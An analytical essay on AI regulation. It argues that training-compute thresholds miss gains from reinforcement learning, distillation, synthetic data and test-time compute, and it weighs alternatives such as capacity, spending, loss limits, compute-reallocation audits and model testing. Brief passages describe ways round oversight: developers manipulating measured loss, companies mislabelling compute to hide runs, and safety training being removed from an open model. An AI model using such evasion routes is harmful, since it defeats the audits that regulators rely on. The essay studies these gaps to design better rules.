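A regulator could account for steady efficiency gains by lowering the compute threshold on a schedule. Methods are harder to account for if they add very different amounts of ability per operation or use compute the rule doesn't count.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o answered 48% correctly and o1 answered 77%. On hard math problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a compute threshold would barely distinguish the two models. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would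 have made almost no difference.

Developers may not keep getting such gains from so little compute. In 2025, Epoch AI found that they were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of total training compute, a law that counts it will capture more of what developers are doing. California's law counts it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). backslashN reports that Anthropic confirmed Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning. If so, leaving it out can't explain why most Claude models are below 10<sup>26</sup>.

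In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and most rules count only the compute used to train the student. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's when one company trains both, but that would be much harder if the teacher belonged to a competitor. Anthropic has said that the Chinese developer MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to imitate it. A regulator looking at MiniMax's own chips would have seen none of the compute used to train Claude.

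Artificial training data causes a similar problem. GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated the data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, while Biden's executive order didn't. Developers now also use models to filter data and to create practice environments for reinforcement learning, with tasks, tools and scoring rules. Some train separate reward models to score the attempts. It is unclear how much of this compute should count toward the finished model, especially if several models share the same data.

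A model can also become more capable without more training if it is given tools, such as a web browser, or more *test-time compute*, the computation it uses while working on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the same models increasingly large test-time budgets, measured in tokens. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a cybersecurity task can take a human expert before the model's chance of success falls below 80%. For the best models, the time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

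About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. In one simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. But scores on a health benchmark stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

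Two people with the same model can therefore get very different abilities from it, depending on how much they can spend. Measuring the model's training compute would not reveal that difference.

### Do thresholds still find the dangerous models?

A compute threshold is a poor test of whether a particular model is dangerous, but Epoch AI defends thresholds as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the unit is the same for every company. In 2025, Epoch AI also expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute.

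That defense works only if the threshold is low enough to catch the leading models, and for Anthropic, 10<sup>26</sup> is mostly too high. Anthropic has called for 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026, according to 机器之心. But if training becomes six times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the lower threshold suggests that it would also cover many more models.

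Each further cut to the compute threshold would bring in more harmless models. A threshold may still be worth having as an easy first filter, but it is already inadequate as the only trigger for safety duties.

### Do leading developers still need large data centers?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had access to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 30 hours. A company that needed compute only for training runs of that size would have had no reason to rent so much.

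The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, is a small part of developing that model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
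|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The rest went to experiments, artificial data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each run from its size and typical rental prices. A large part of MiniMax's total depends on one video model, and its share would be about 12% without its video models. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the difference in FLOP is probably smaller.

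These numbers weaken the case for training thresholds and strengthen the case for watching data centers. A rule that covers only final training runs misses around 80 to 90% of what these companies spent on research compute, but nearly all the work it misses still needs AI chips. Reinforcement learning also needs them, even though a developer can spread it over more sites. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms may have driven most of the recent progress, but developers find better algorithms by running many experiments.

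Running many AI agents also takes a lot of hardware. AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, and that an agent uses billions of tokens to do a week of human work. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter. A billion tokens then take 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed, a guess at what inference achieves, would need about 280 hours, so each agent would occupy nearly two chips for a week. A company that wanted 100,000 agents to do research around the clock would need roughly 170,000 H100s. Better software could lower that number a lot, but the company could then run more agents.

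The claim that leading developers need large data centers holds up well, but a model can be dangerous without being the best. Leaders run the experiments, and followers can copy the results by learning from publications and rumors, imitating a leader's model, or just finding out that something is possible. Epoch AI expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, since they can skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

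This limit matters most for a treaty. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such plan would let developers publish their algorithms, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need fewer chips than the planners thought, small hidden clusters become a threat sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which Kaplan's figures don't show.

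MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today could be trained within that limit in about two and a half years. At 1.9-fold a year, it would take about seven. The draft's restrictions on research might slow this progress, and so might its limits on large clusters, which would leave researchers less compute for the experiments that produce better training methods. If algorithms still kept improving, control over data centers would delay a given ability but couldn't prevent it forever.

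### What rules could measure instead

The simplest alternative is to use a developer's total computing capacity. A law could apply to any company that can use more than, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had at least six times that much at the end of 2025. As with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for company-level rules, the regulator wouldn't have to decide which operations counted as training. But a capacity rule would miss small, efficient developers, and the regulator would learn from it which companies to examine, not what they were doing.

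Laws could also set thresholds based on spending. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Z.ai and MiniMax both spent more than $100 million a year on research compute alone, and MiniMax spent an estimated $18 million on one model. Magic's $0.5 million run would fall below the single-model threshold, as would a later run costing about $4 million. Unlike FLOP thresholds, spending thresholds cover experiments and data as well as chips, but they also become less strict as training gets cheaper.

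OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a limit on FLOP, such a limit would account for better algorithms, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

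Developers could also manipulate the measured loss. Kaplan's examples include changing how a run ends and adding goals other than predicting text, either of which can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They would accept such a limit as one part of a broader system but consider other proposals better.

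A more ambitious approach would measure how each company divides its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours of every job and record who ran it, on which chips and for what purpose. Each company would sort its jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, such as safety. A government could then limit the share that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

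This would cover experiments, reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data and AI agents doing research, whatever the size of the final training run. It would also distinguish inference for customers from a company's internal use of its own models, which could speed up AI research. A cap on all inference would mostly burden ordinary users.

The categories are hard to check. A cloud provider can confirm the total number of chip-hours but usually not what they were used for, and Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capability research and other work is blurred. A company might also mislabel its research or do some of it on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer with 1.19 million H100-equivalents could hide the use of about 71,000 of them, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup>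 FLOP in three weeks. The method could therefore show that a company had broadly slowed its research, but not that it had avoided a particular run.

California's legislators are considering a similar measure. SB 27, introduced on December 7, 2026, would limit the share of compute that companies may use for AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

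A government could also test the models themselves. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes recommendations that California published in November, which include independent safety tests throughout training, development and use. Testing addresses dangerous abilities more directly than counting chips does. But testers need to know which models exist, including those a company uses only internally, and data center records could help reveal whether a company had left one out. AISI's results also mean that a dangerous model can look safe when it is tested with a small token budget.

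### Models that anyone can download

These measures have little effect on a model once its developer publishes the parameters. Users can run their own copies, so limits on the developer's capacity, spending or research don't apply to them. They can also remove safety training cheaply, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat.

Large-scale use would still require a lot of hardware. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 10,000 agents working around the clock would need about 17,000 H100s. On Nvidia's newest racks, those agents would need only about 5 MW, and satellites could easily miss a site that small. But anyone who rented that much compute would appear in a cloud provider's records. A single agent needs only about two H100s, and regulators could not plausibly detect it through rules for data centers. If the danger comes from one person getting help with a biological weapon, a single agent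 could be enough.

For published models, the last practical chance to apply a rule is before release, and the duty has to fall on the developer. The developer would need to test the model with much larger token budgets than most users can afford at the time, because computing gets cheaper and nobody can recall the copies once a task that cost thousands of dollars costs only a few.
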